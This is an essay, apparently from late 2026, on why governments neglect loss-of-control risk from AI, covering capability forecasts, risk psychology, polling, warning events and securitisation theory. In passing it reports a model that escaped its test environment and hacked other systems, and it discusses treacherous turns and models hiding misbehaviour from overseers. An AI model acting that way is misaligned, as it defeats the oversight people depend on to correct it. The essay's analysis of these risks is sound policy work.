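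People have some reason to be suspicious of forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, includes Herbert Simon's forecast in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do, and Marvin Minsky's in 1970 that within eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person. Both men helped found AI research. A politician who has heard a few such failed forecasts will remember them, even though a list of failures can't show how often forecasts fail.

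Recent forecasts have also moved back and forth. Wiblin (2026) described how forecasts of short timelines spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and how people then moved their dates later in the second half of the year than they had been before those models appeared. In 2026 the dates moved earlier again. Revising a forecast on new evidence is good practice, but a minister who reads only the headlines may notice only that the experts keep changing their minds.

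Menon and Zhang did not test credibility, so that explanation remains a plausible guess, though a Swedish survey gives it some indirect support. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked 1,026 people in 2024 whether AI would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. About 66% said never, 11% said in more than twenty years, and about 10% said within ten years. Only a quarter of the people invited took part, so the exact figures may be off. But most respondents thought such machines would never arrive, so the predicted date would make no difference to them.

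The experiment has other limits as a guide to existential risk. It was about jobs, which people can lose and replace, and most of the policies would help workers cope with the change instead of preventing it. Support may also have had little room to rise, since Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found substantial demand for government action on AI and jobs in a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. People who are unmoved by a predicted date for automation might still react strongly to one for extinction. However, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns built on extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation either.

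The participants were also members of the public who read one text once. Officials hear the same warning many times and can ask for the evidence behind it. The date could matter a great deal to a security agency that plans its budget five years ahead, even if it makes no difference to voters. The experiment is evidence that nearer dates will not make the public demand action, but it is weaker evidence about how governments will respond.

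### Is the threat still distant?

Most of the new measurements available to officials at the end of 2026 pointed to earlier dates. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours for public models.

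Earlier that month METR had also studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Better AI could then produce still better AI, in which case forecasts that assume a steady pace would give dates that are too late.

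The forecasters at the AI Futures Project responded by predicting earlier dates. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. After the METR study, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a "superhuman AI researcher", a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it, in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up as large as the one they now inferred had been under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

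Most other forecasters had also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. In a survey at the end of 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

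This complicates the credibility explanation. A careful official who dismissed company leaders' statements as salesmanship and relied on superforecasters instead would have had the worse forecast. But Todd also found that forecasters had been right to expect no large effect on employment or GDP so far. The people in Menon and Zhang's study who doubted that AI would transform work by 2026 were therefore fairly accurate about that date, and politicians who follow unemployment figures more closely than AI's progress in mathematics have seen little cause for alarm.

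Several critics doubt the forecasters' interpretation of progress on these tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI to be useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train on them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's tests with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's.

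The measurements also have statistical problems, though these matter less for the dates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that lengthening the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a tenfold increase doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that factor equals only a little over four months of progress. Naam's gap is much larger and raises the more serious question of whether the tests resemble real work.

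Fast progress in research also wouldn't guarantee superintelligence soon afterwards. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, greatly shortened his forecast for the automation of AI research, but became only moderately more confident that it would be followed by an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster. He thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold back such an explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, defend the rival view that AI will change society gradually, as earlier important technologies did.

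Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers cited by Fors Connolly and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at all tasks and 2116 for the automation of all occupations. The dates in the table refer to different milestones, and none is a forecast of loss of control. The table includes the economist Ege Erdil's date of 2045, which Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives as an example of a long forecast.

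| Who made the forecast | Milestone | Expected date | Weight of a loss of 100 at that date, at 5% a year from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | 2027 | 95 |
| Erdil | AI that can do all remote work | 2045 | 40 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at all tasks | 2047 | 36 |
| The same researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 | 1 |

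If loss of control became possible at one of these dates, moving the date from 2027 to 2045 would reduce its present weight by a factor of about 2.4, while lowering the chance that it happens at all from 10% to 0.1% would reduce it by a factor of 100. So, leaving aside the 2116 date, an official who discounts at an ordinary rate should care much more about whether the danger is real than about exactly when it would arrive. Distance was a much better reason for inaction when experts' forecasts pointed to the end of the century.

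Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, made a similar point. She found that industry leaders and traditional sceptics had come to forecast human-level AI within three to twenty years. As Forethought describes her argument, a "short" timeline once meant ten to twenty years, and people who held one saw it as a reason to start preparing at once. Governments that waited for shorter forecasts have used up some of that time. If Lifland and colleagues are right, too little is left to build the kind of international institutions that Bostrom and colleagues (2020) noted usually take years or decades.

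The evidence for the earliest dates is also hard for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other AI developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Legislators who want to know how near the danger is must therefore rely on METR's judgement unless the government obtains the material itself. Even if METR is right, its judgement alone is a poor basis for asking voters to accept large sacrifices.

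### Institutions for the long term

Some countries have tried to counter short-termism by giving an official or a committee the job of considering people not yet born. Many of these bodies did not last. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001, with the power to ask for time to comment on bills, and let the post lapse after a single term. Hungary set up a similar commissioner in 2008 and moved the role into a general ombudsman's office a few years later. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment to study long-term questions but closed it in the 1990s. John points out that a leader who creates an institution for future generations can't stop a successor from abolishing it.

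The bodies that still exist mostly give advice. Finland has a parliamentary committee that works as a think tank on long-term questions, and Singapore has a Centre for Strategic Futures in the prime minister's office. John credits the centre with helping Singapore think about unlikely but very bad events, but he doesn't measure how its advice changed policy.

Wales has one of the stronger legal protections for future generations. A 2015 law requires public bodies to consider their well-being, and a commissioner can review those bodies' decisions and recommend changes but can't overrule them. The commissioner's best-known success came in 2019, when the Welsh government cancelled a motorway around Newport that she had opposed. The government also cited the cost, which was well over £1 billion, so it might have cancelled the road anyway. It still gave up something visible partly for the sake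 of later benefits, but a road is much easier to stop than AI because the government didn't have to worry that another country would build it instead.

Other proposals would change how governments make ordinary decisions. A British bill that John supported would have required each new bill to come with an assessment of its effects over the next 25 years, or an explanation of why there wasn't one. John liked the long period but wanted no limit, because politicians can push costs just beyond any fixed date. He also favoured assemblies of randomly chosen citizens, who don't need to win elections or raise campaign money. Both ideas address officeholders' incentives, but they would do little about doubts over the threat itself unless the assessors could say something credible about a technology that forecasters have repeatedly misjudged.

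The designers of most of these institutions were thinking of slow problems, such as climate change and pensions, where an adviser can still help by changing a decision in five years' time. If the danger from AI is one or two years away, a new commissioner might barely have time to hire staff. If it is twenty years away, the office would have to survive about five elections, and neither the Israeli nor the Hungarian commissioner lasted nearly that long.

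Baum recommends instead looking for measures that also bring benefits people already want. For AI, better security at the leading companies is a good candidate. It would make it harder for foreign spies to steal advanced systems, which a minister could present as a success before the next election, and would also keep dangerous systems away from people who might use them carelessly. The method works less well for slowing AI down, because that requires a large sacrifice now and most of the benefit is invisible. Baum lists giving up a technology among the measures that demand great sacrifice and may make sense only to people who care about the far future.

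## A danger without precedent, image or victim

In Menon and Zhang's study, people who saw a forecast became more worried about unemployment but no more supportive of any policy to deal with it. People can evidently believe in a danger without wanting anything done about it, and psychologists have several explanations for this.

Yudkowsky applied some of them to extinction in a 2008 book chapter, *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgement of Global Risks*. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener later named the problem in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). In the tragedy of the commons, people overuse something they share, such as a fishery, but societies can learn to stop because they see it happen repeatedly. Wiener's "uncommons" are catastrophes so rare that societies can't learn from experience. He argued that people neglect them because no example comes to mind and because concern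 doesn't grow in proportion to the number of deaths. The law also does little to deter people from a mistake that would destroy the courts and everyone else.

### Four explanations and how they have held up

**Availability.** People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, and nobody can remember a human extinction. Yudkowsky illustrated the effect mainly with flooding. People on flood plains often turned down insurance even when the government heavily subsidised it, and those who had lived through small floods treated them as the worst that could happen.

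This effect has also held up outside the laboratory. The economist Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that when a flood hits an American community, purchases of flood insurance jump the following year and then fall back to their old level over about nine years. Purchases also rose about a third as much in towns that stayed dry but received the same television stations. Pictures can therefore partly substitute for experience.

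The theory fits AI less well. Wiener expected experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, because experts can reason about things they have never seen. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 400 US voters and 120 AI experts to rate 18 dangers from AI. Both groups thought existential risks less likely than the other dangers but more severe. However, the voters thought existential risks more likely than the experts did, which is the opposite of what Wiener predicted. The experts were machine-learning researchers, not specialists in disasters, and only 120 of the 8,000 invited took part. Even so, the result suggests that ordinary people can imagine the danger, perhaps because they have seen it in films.

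**Scope insensitivity.** In a study that Yudkowsky made famous among people who worry about extinction, three groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. This is an extreme case, since many later surveys have found that people will pay more to prevent more harm, though usually much less than in proportion. The evidence is weaker for a related claim, that one named victim moves people more than a statistic. A 2016 meta-analysis found only a very small average effect, and a 2023 attempt to repeat the best-known experiment found none.

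For *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought the step from 80% to everyone was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%. The figure rose to about half when the researchers reminded people to consider the long-term consequences. Many people apparently recognize what is special about extinction only when prompted.

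**Avoidance of death.** According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people cling to what they already believe. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a warning as stark as "everyone dies" will catch people's attention and then lose it. This is the shakiest of the four explanations, although they call the underlying psychology well established. In the Many Labs 4 project, about twenty laboratories repeated a classic experiment in which people write about their own death and then judge essays for and against their country. They found no effect on those judgments, although defenders of the theory disputed the analysis.

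Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 127 papers and found that frightening messages about health are generally at least modestly effective at changing attitudes and behaviour, and more so when they also tell people what to do. A smoker can stop smoking, but a person who has just read about superintelligence has no comparable step to take. The lack of a remedy may therefore explain more of the public's inaction than the fear of death does.

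**Lack of personal reference.** People remember a word better after deciding whether it describes them. Psychologists have reproduced this result many times, but it concerns memory. Trippenbach and colleagues extend it to politics, arguing that people engage with dangers they can connect to their own lives, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for this in the case of AI. Participants in their focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. This suggests that a personal danger can lead people to take private precautions instead of demanding government action.

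### What mobilised people in the Seismic study

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

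Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, which did well whatever the wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Those about existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, though they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the order of the themes is probably not due to chance. But the scores are relative. A score of zero means that people picked a message as best about as often as they picked it as worst, and some message has to come last even if all 18 are persuasive. The study had no control group that read nothing, so it can't show how many more people would sign a petition after reading about jobs, or whether the extinction messages persuaded anybody. The "effect size" only ranks the themes, which is almost enough for a campaigner choosing one leaflet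 to print but far from enough for a government trying to predict how the public would respond to a serious warning.

The result most relevant to national security is that messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Both kinds of message involve mass death, so avoidance of death can't explain the difference. It more likely arises because people know what a bomb does and can imagine somebody using one.

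Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which promotes public action on AI, and one of their co-authors works for a campaign agency. Three months before the message test, a press release for the foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* presented children, relationships, jobs and mental health as the concerns that would mobilise people. The test therefore supported a strategy the organisation had publicly adopted. But the researchers take extinction seriously and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to find that the same warnings fail to move most people.

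They hope that public anger about everyday harms will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety tests before release and independent audits. They admit that this anger might produce only age limits on chatbots. Whether the indirect route works depends on which rules legislators choose to write once they have the public's attention.

### Extinction warnings that did persuade

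Some audiences do respond to warnings about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of people before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes on why superintelligence would probably kill everyone, then took questions and counterarguments for about 48 minutes. The 89 people who answered both surveys estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, and their median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

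Soares, the speaker, co-wrote both the study and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book the audience had chosen to come and hear about. Their estimates were already high before he spoke. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question. Some of the audience may also have felt pressure to agree with him. Still, the change among newcomers is large, and it does not fit well with the idea that people cannot engage with the subject. But it took an hour, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues tested short written messages, which are closer to what most voters will see.

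In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups of liberals and conservatives, who turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two versions of the case for regulation. The first based its argument for taking catastrophe seriously on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found that argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second version replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Participants then stopped treating catastrophe as conjecture, and many were horrified.

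Engagious gives no sample size and changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the incident may not explain all of the effect. The new script also acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Trippenbach and colleagues fear that films such as *The Terminator* make the danger look like entertainment, but in these groups the films seem to have given people something familiar to compare the danger to once they knew about a real case.

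These tests suggest that a long argument or a real incident can make people believe in the danger. Survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi also found that reading about existential risk increases concern about it. None of this evidence shows that persuaded people then put AI ahead of their other worries. In Engagious' first round, participants supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so doubt about the danger was not keeping them from supporting regulation.

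### Most people agree, but few put it first

In 2023 hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares cite a poll from that year in which most US voters agreed with it. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) collects later polls on AI and on what mattered to voters in November 2026. AP-NORC (2025) asked Americans to name problems in their own words. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff what voters would care about. Zhang and Johnson, in *AI becomes a top global concern*, describe a survey in 15 countries.

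| Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Should reducing extinction risk from AI be a global priority? | 1,001 US voters, July 2023 | 70% agreed |
| Are guardrails on AI important? | 1,202 US adults, September 2026 | 91% said yes |
| Which problems should the government work on? (Up to five, in own words) | US adults, December 2025 | AI was not among the ten most common answers |
| Which issues are among the most important to your vote? | 1,119 US adults, October 2026 | Economy 85%, Iran war 64%, AI 35% |
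| Which three issues will matter most to voters? | Senior congressional staff, April 2026 | Inflation 93%, national security and foreign policy 23%, AI and data centres 6% |
| What are your top concerns for the next five years? | Over 18,000 people in 15 countries | Just over a third chose AI |

These results are consistent. If a hundred voters all rated the danger from AI at seven out of ten and the cost of living at nine, every one would agree that AI should be a priority, and none would name it as the top problem. Ranking problems also forces people to choose between them, which agreeing with a statement doesn't.

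The same holds for concern about particular dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% of people say they are concerned about loss of control over AI. In their foundation's survey of roughly 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships. Concern about loss of control is about as widespread as concern about the subjects that mobilise people best, but it seems to lack intensity, or a connection to anything people would do about it. People in the same five countries ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

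Poll results on AI depend heavily on how the question is asked. When Americans could mark as many issues as they liked, 35% marked AI, but 1% named advancing technology when Gallup asked for a single top problem. When the question was about the next five years, AI ranked above immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry, and many people said AI "taking control" was a major source of anxiety. People may rank the danger low partly because most polls ask about the present.

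A war that has already started does outrank AI in polls. But the ten most common answers in December 2025 were all domestic matters, such as immigration, the economy and health care, and none was a security threat. Pandemics and nuclear war, the two other dangers in the extinction statement, were also missing from the top ten, yet governments maintain large institutions to deal with both. So a low place in the polls can't by itself explain why a government neglects a danger.

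Low public concern removes one source of pressure on governments to act. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that when the public ranks an issue low, policy depends mostly on elites and institutions. Established security agencies can work under those conditions, but a legislator who wants to create a new institution has to persuade colleagues whose staff think almost no voters will reward them for supporting it.

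The parts of AI that people can see have been gaining attention. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who worry that technology will make their job obsolete rose seven points to 27%. Residents can photograph a data centre and object to it at a council meeting. In October 2026, 30% of registered voters told Gallup that data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote.

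### When a disaster changes policy

If people respond to things they can see, a visible accident might persuade them where arguments have not. Bostrom thought in 2013 that a catastrophe humanity survived might one day build support for prevention. A *warning event* is a harmful but survivable incident that makes a larger danger visible. Such an event would give people an example to remember, and it would probably have victims.

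In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that policy changes when attention to a problem coincides with a ready solution and favourable politics. An ordinary disaster supplies only the attention. Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997), and found that the policy response depended heavily on whether an organised group had proposals ready. A community of scientists and engineers pressed for safer buildings after earthquakes, but hurricanes had no such community, so Congress mostly argued about relief.

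The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 prompted Congress to pass a law on liability for oil spills in August 1990, after years of failing to agree on one. The drafts already existed, the culprit was obvious, and television had shown the dead seabirds.

Attention fades quickly, so timing matters. Gallup (2022) found that 55% of US voters rated gun policy extremely important to their vote shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Four months later, the figure had fallen by 17 points. Congress passed a gun law in between, about a month after the shooting, but it was modest, and an even deadlier school shooting in 2012 had produced no major federal law.

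A large disaster does not guarantee a response either. Even after COVID-19, Congress dropped most of the proposed spending on pandemic prevention, which fits Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters reward relief but not preparation. Pew Research Center's *International Opinion on Global Threats* (2025) found that concern about infectious diseases had declined across the countries surveyed, while terrorism remained among the leading perceived threats.

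Small incidents can even make people less careful. Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and colleagues found that people who saw a near miss with a hurricane as a disaster that hadn't happened became less willing to protect themselves, while those who saw it as a disaster that had almost happened became more willing. Officials could take either view of an AI system that escaped its test environment and was then shut down. The developer would have an interest in saying that the safeguards worked, and critics would say that everyone was lucky. If several such incidents end without serious harm, officials may assume they have seen the worst case, as the flood-plain residents Yudkowsky describes did after small floods.

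After a warning event involving AI, governments would at least have proposals to consider. Engagious' participants had already backed government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a way to switch systems off in a crisis. It would be harder to decide what the event was a warning of. If an AI system broke into a hospital's computer network on its own initiative, the agencies that deal with hackers would respond first and would know how to improve the hospital's defences. That would be useful, but it wouldn't settle whether anyone could control a more capable system. Bostrom's fear that money for existential risk would go to more familiar dangers applies here too.

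### If the system gives no warning

The idea assumes that a dangerous AI system will make a noticeable mistake before it becomes unstoppable. A system capable of Bostrom's treacherous turn would avoid making one, so the accident would have to come from a system able to do serious harm but too weak or too careless to hide it.

The incidents of 2026 show that at least some AI systems misbehave visibly while people can still stop them. With many developers and many models, systems that hide misbehaviour badly are also likely to be caught before those that hide it well. This weakens the objection but does not remove it. Developers will correct the behaviour they catch, and a later model might then cause fewer incidents either because it is safer or because it is better at hiding misbehaviour. Governments could not tell which from the incident record alone.

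A year without a visible AI incident is reassuring only to the extent that a dangerous system would have caused one. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that the latest systems would resist human control if they could. If such systems had a 50% chance of causing a visible incident within a year, a year without one would lower the official's estimate to about 11%. If they had only a 10% chance, the estimate would fall only to about 18%. An official who takes the lack of incidents to mean that the systems are safe is assuming that a dangerous system would be bad at hiding, and that assumption becomes less reliable as systems improve.

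Even a clear warning has to come early enough for governments to act on it. Congress took 17 months to pass the oil-spill law, even though it already had drafts and didn't need any other country's agreement. If Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 is right, a government that starts work only after the warning may still be holding hearings when AI systems begin doing most of the research on their successors.

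## How an issue becomes a matter of security

Congress moved much faster after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than it had after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which gave American investigators wider surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks. Officials had proposals ready in both cases, including some that Congress had rejected before the attacks. But in 2001 legislators believed the country itself was in danger, and within weeks they passed measures they would normally have debated for years.

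Securitisation theory is an account of how people come to accept such a claim. The international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998).

### The parts of a security claim

In securitisation theory, a speaker tells an audience that an issue threatens the survival of something they value, called the *referent object*, and that the danger justifies measures they would normally refuse. If the audience agrees, the speaker has securitised the issue.

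| Part of the claim | Terrorism after September 2001 | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The president | Mostly researchers, and some company leaders |
| Threat | A group that had just killed nearly 3,000 people | Future systems that people could not correct or stop |
| Referent object | The United States | Humanity |
| Audience | Congress, the American public and allied governments | The public and government of every country with leading AI developers |
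| Exceptional measures | War, surveillance and detention without trial | No agreed list; some people propose international limits on development |

Buzan and colleagues use "existential threat" for anything that endangers the survival of the referent object (the thing to be protected), which may be a single state. Terrorists can therefore pose an existential threat in this sense without posing an existential risk to humanity.

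An introduction to securitization theory by E-International Relations quotes the theorists' comparison of a security claim to a bet, a promise or the naming of a ship, where saying the words is itself the act. But a passer-by can't name a ship, and a researcher can't give officials new powers by declaring an emergency. Vuori, in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024), distinguishes audiences that can offer moral support from those that can grant powers. This helps explain why little followed when most US voters endorsed the statement on extinction risk from AI in a poll. They offered moral support, but only legislatures and governments could grant powers.

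The theory is about what people accept as a threat, whether or not it is one. In 2002 and 2003 the American and British governments persuaded their legislatures that Iraq's weapons of mass destruction justified a war, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. Before 2020, few governments treated a pandemic as a matter of survival, although scientists had warned of one for years. Governments could also be wrong about loss of control over AI, whether they securitise it or ignore it.

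A leader who calls an issue a matter of survival also takes a political risk. Vuori reports that Wæver compares this to raising a bet, since the leader has more to lose if the response fails. Wæver describes *insecurity* as facing a threat with no certain measure against it. A minister who declared an emergency over superintelligence today would be announcing insecurity in this sense, because nobody is certain how to control such a system. In an emergency over hackers, the minister could at least send people to repair the networks.

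Wæver, the theory's main author, developed it in Europe in the late 1980s, when governments could use talk of national security to shut down democratic debate. He recommended "less security, more politics", so campaigners who want governments to treat AI as a security emergency are asking for something he generally distrusted.

Governments may not need securitisation for every measure. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out that the reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order resemble those that drug companies and aircraft makers have long followed. They think securitisation would probably have to come first if a government or an international agency wanted to register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability. Governments have not securitised loss of control, but this matters less if testing and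 reporting would be enough to prevent it.

### Why people rally to a nation more easily than to humanity

Most security claims concern states and nations. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, explain that groups of this size can easily present one another as threats, whereas it is hard to find an audience for claims on behalf of individuals or the whole world. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells interpret their argument, nations last longer as referent objects because each faces a clearly defined "other", which strengthens its sense of identity. Humanity as a whole has no outside group to play the role that Russia plays for Poland.

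Buzan and Wæver call securitisation on a scale above the state *macrosecuritisation*. They proposed four examples: the Cold War, the movement against nuclear weapons, climate change and the "war on terror". Comparing these examples is a rough test of whether having an enemy matters. During the Cold War, each side claimed to be defending a way of life that would be best for everyone against the other side. The war on terror also had an enemy, and Vuori judges that the United States was at first very successful in getting allies, competitors and even hostile states to take part. Climate change has no enemy, and Vuori finds that governments have mostly dealt with it through ordinary politics, even when they describe it in apocalyptic terms.

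The pattern fits the theory, but the examples differ in other ways. Climate change is slow, and dealing with it means replacing much of the world's energy supply, so governments might have kept it within ordinary politics even if a foreign state had been causing it on purpose. Nathan Sears, who studied past attempts to have threats to humanity treated as matters of security, blamed their failure mostly on rivalry between great powers.

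Warnings about superintelligence, like those about climate change, involve no foreign enemy. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) analyse a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that warns of extinction from AI. In MIRI's account, governments, armed forces or laboratories might gain great power for a while by controlling superintelligence. But if its goals conflicted with people's interests, the superintelligence itself would end up with the power, and all of humanity would lose. This is a clear example of a *humanity narrative*, an account of AI danger in which all people need protection from the technology itself. In a *national-security narrative*, a state needs protection, usually from a rival or an attacker.

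An AI system could perhaps serve as the enemy. Ronald Reagan told the United Nations in 1987 that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced an alien threat, and a hostile superintelligence is probably the closest thing to one that people could build. But superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and governments count on the companies trying to build it for economic growth and military strength. It is hard to rally a country against something its own leading companies are making. Participants in Engagious' focus groups were horrified by a model that had escaped its test environment, so an AI system that openly resisted people might be easier to treat as an enemy.

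The humanity narrative also has no ministry to promote it. A defence minister has a budget, intelligence reports and a legal duty to protect the nation, but no official has the same duty towards humanity. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of advanced AI, notes that security establishments can classify information and restrict who takes part in strategic AI programmes, which gives them unusual control over how others see the danger. Scientists who speak for humanity can publish open letters, but they don't have these powers.

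The law also makes it easier to act on national threats than on global ones. Vuori observes that most legal systems provide for national emergencies, so declaring one gives officials additional powers. Declaring a global emergency generally has no such effect. When international bodies declare a climate emergency, for example, they recognise that the problem is serious but give officials no new powers.

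People may also have good reasons to distrust claims made on behalf of humanity. Hobson and Corry (2023) argue in *Existential security* that the word "humanity" can hide large differences in who causes a danger and who suffers from it, and that a powerful group could present its own interests as everyone's. They regard the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom discusses in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* as the most dramatic sign of where this thinking can lead. If the countries that lead in AI asked the rest of the world to give up advanced chips for humanity's sake, poorer countries might reasonably suspect them of protecting their own advantage.

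Governments abuse claims of national security too, so this is partly an objection to securitisation in general. But citizens of a democracy can at least vote out a government that exaggerates a threat to the nation, or challenge it in court, while they have no comparable way to remove someone who claims to speak for humanity.

### Threats and risks

An official who can't name an attacker can still describe AI as a risk. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, distinguishes threats, which cause harm directly, from risks, which are conditions that make harm possible. If a gang is preparing to break into a hospital's network, the gang is a threat, while the hospital's outdated software is a risk that remains after the police arrest the gang.

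In *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2024) studied whether governments had securitised their preparations for a changing climate. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt their scheme to AI. In the scheme, officials who describe a problem as a threat can justify secrecy and action without the usual constraints, because survival is at stake. Officials who describe it as a risk can justify precautions, such as safety margins and regular monitoring, that may continue indefinitely. In normal politics, officials weigh the problem against other things people want and look for a compromise.

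Scholars disagree about whether treating an issue as a risk counts as securitising it. Corry considers it a separate process, with its own advantages and dangers, and calls it "riskification". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call it "risk-based securitisation", because a government can use ordinary regulation and still single out AI as a special danger to the nation. The choice of definition affects how much securitisation a researcher will find. By Corry's, a country with strict AI safety rules but no emergency powers hasn't securitised AI.

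Loss of control is better described as a risk than as a threat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives conditions for it, such as where people deploy a system, and a regulator can work on each of them without identifying an enemy. Describing it as a risk gives ministers less reason to act immediately, but probably justifies more useful measures. A secret emergency programme, for example, would do little to help outside experts find faults in a company's model.

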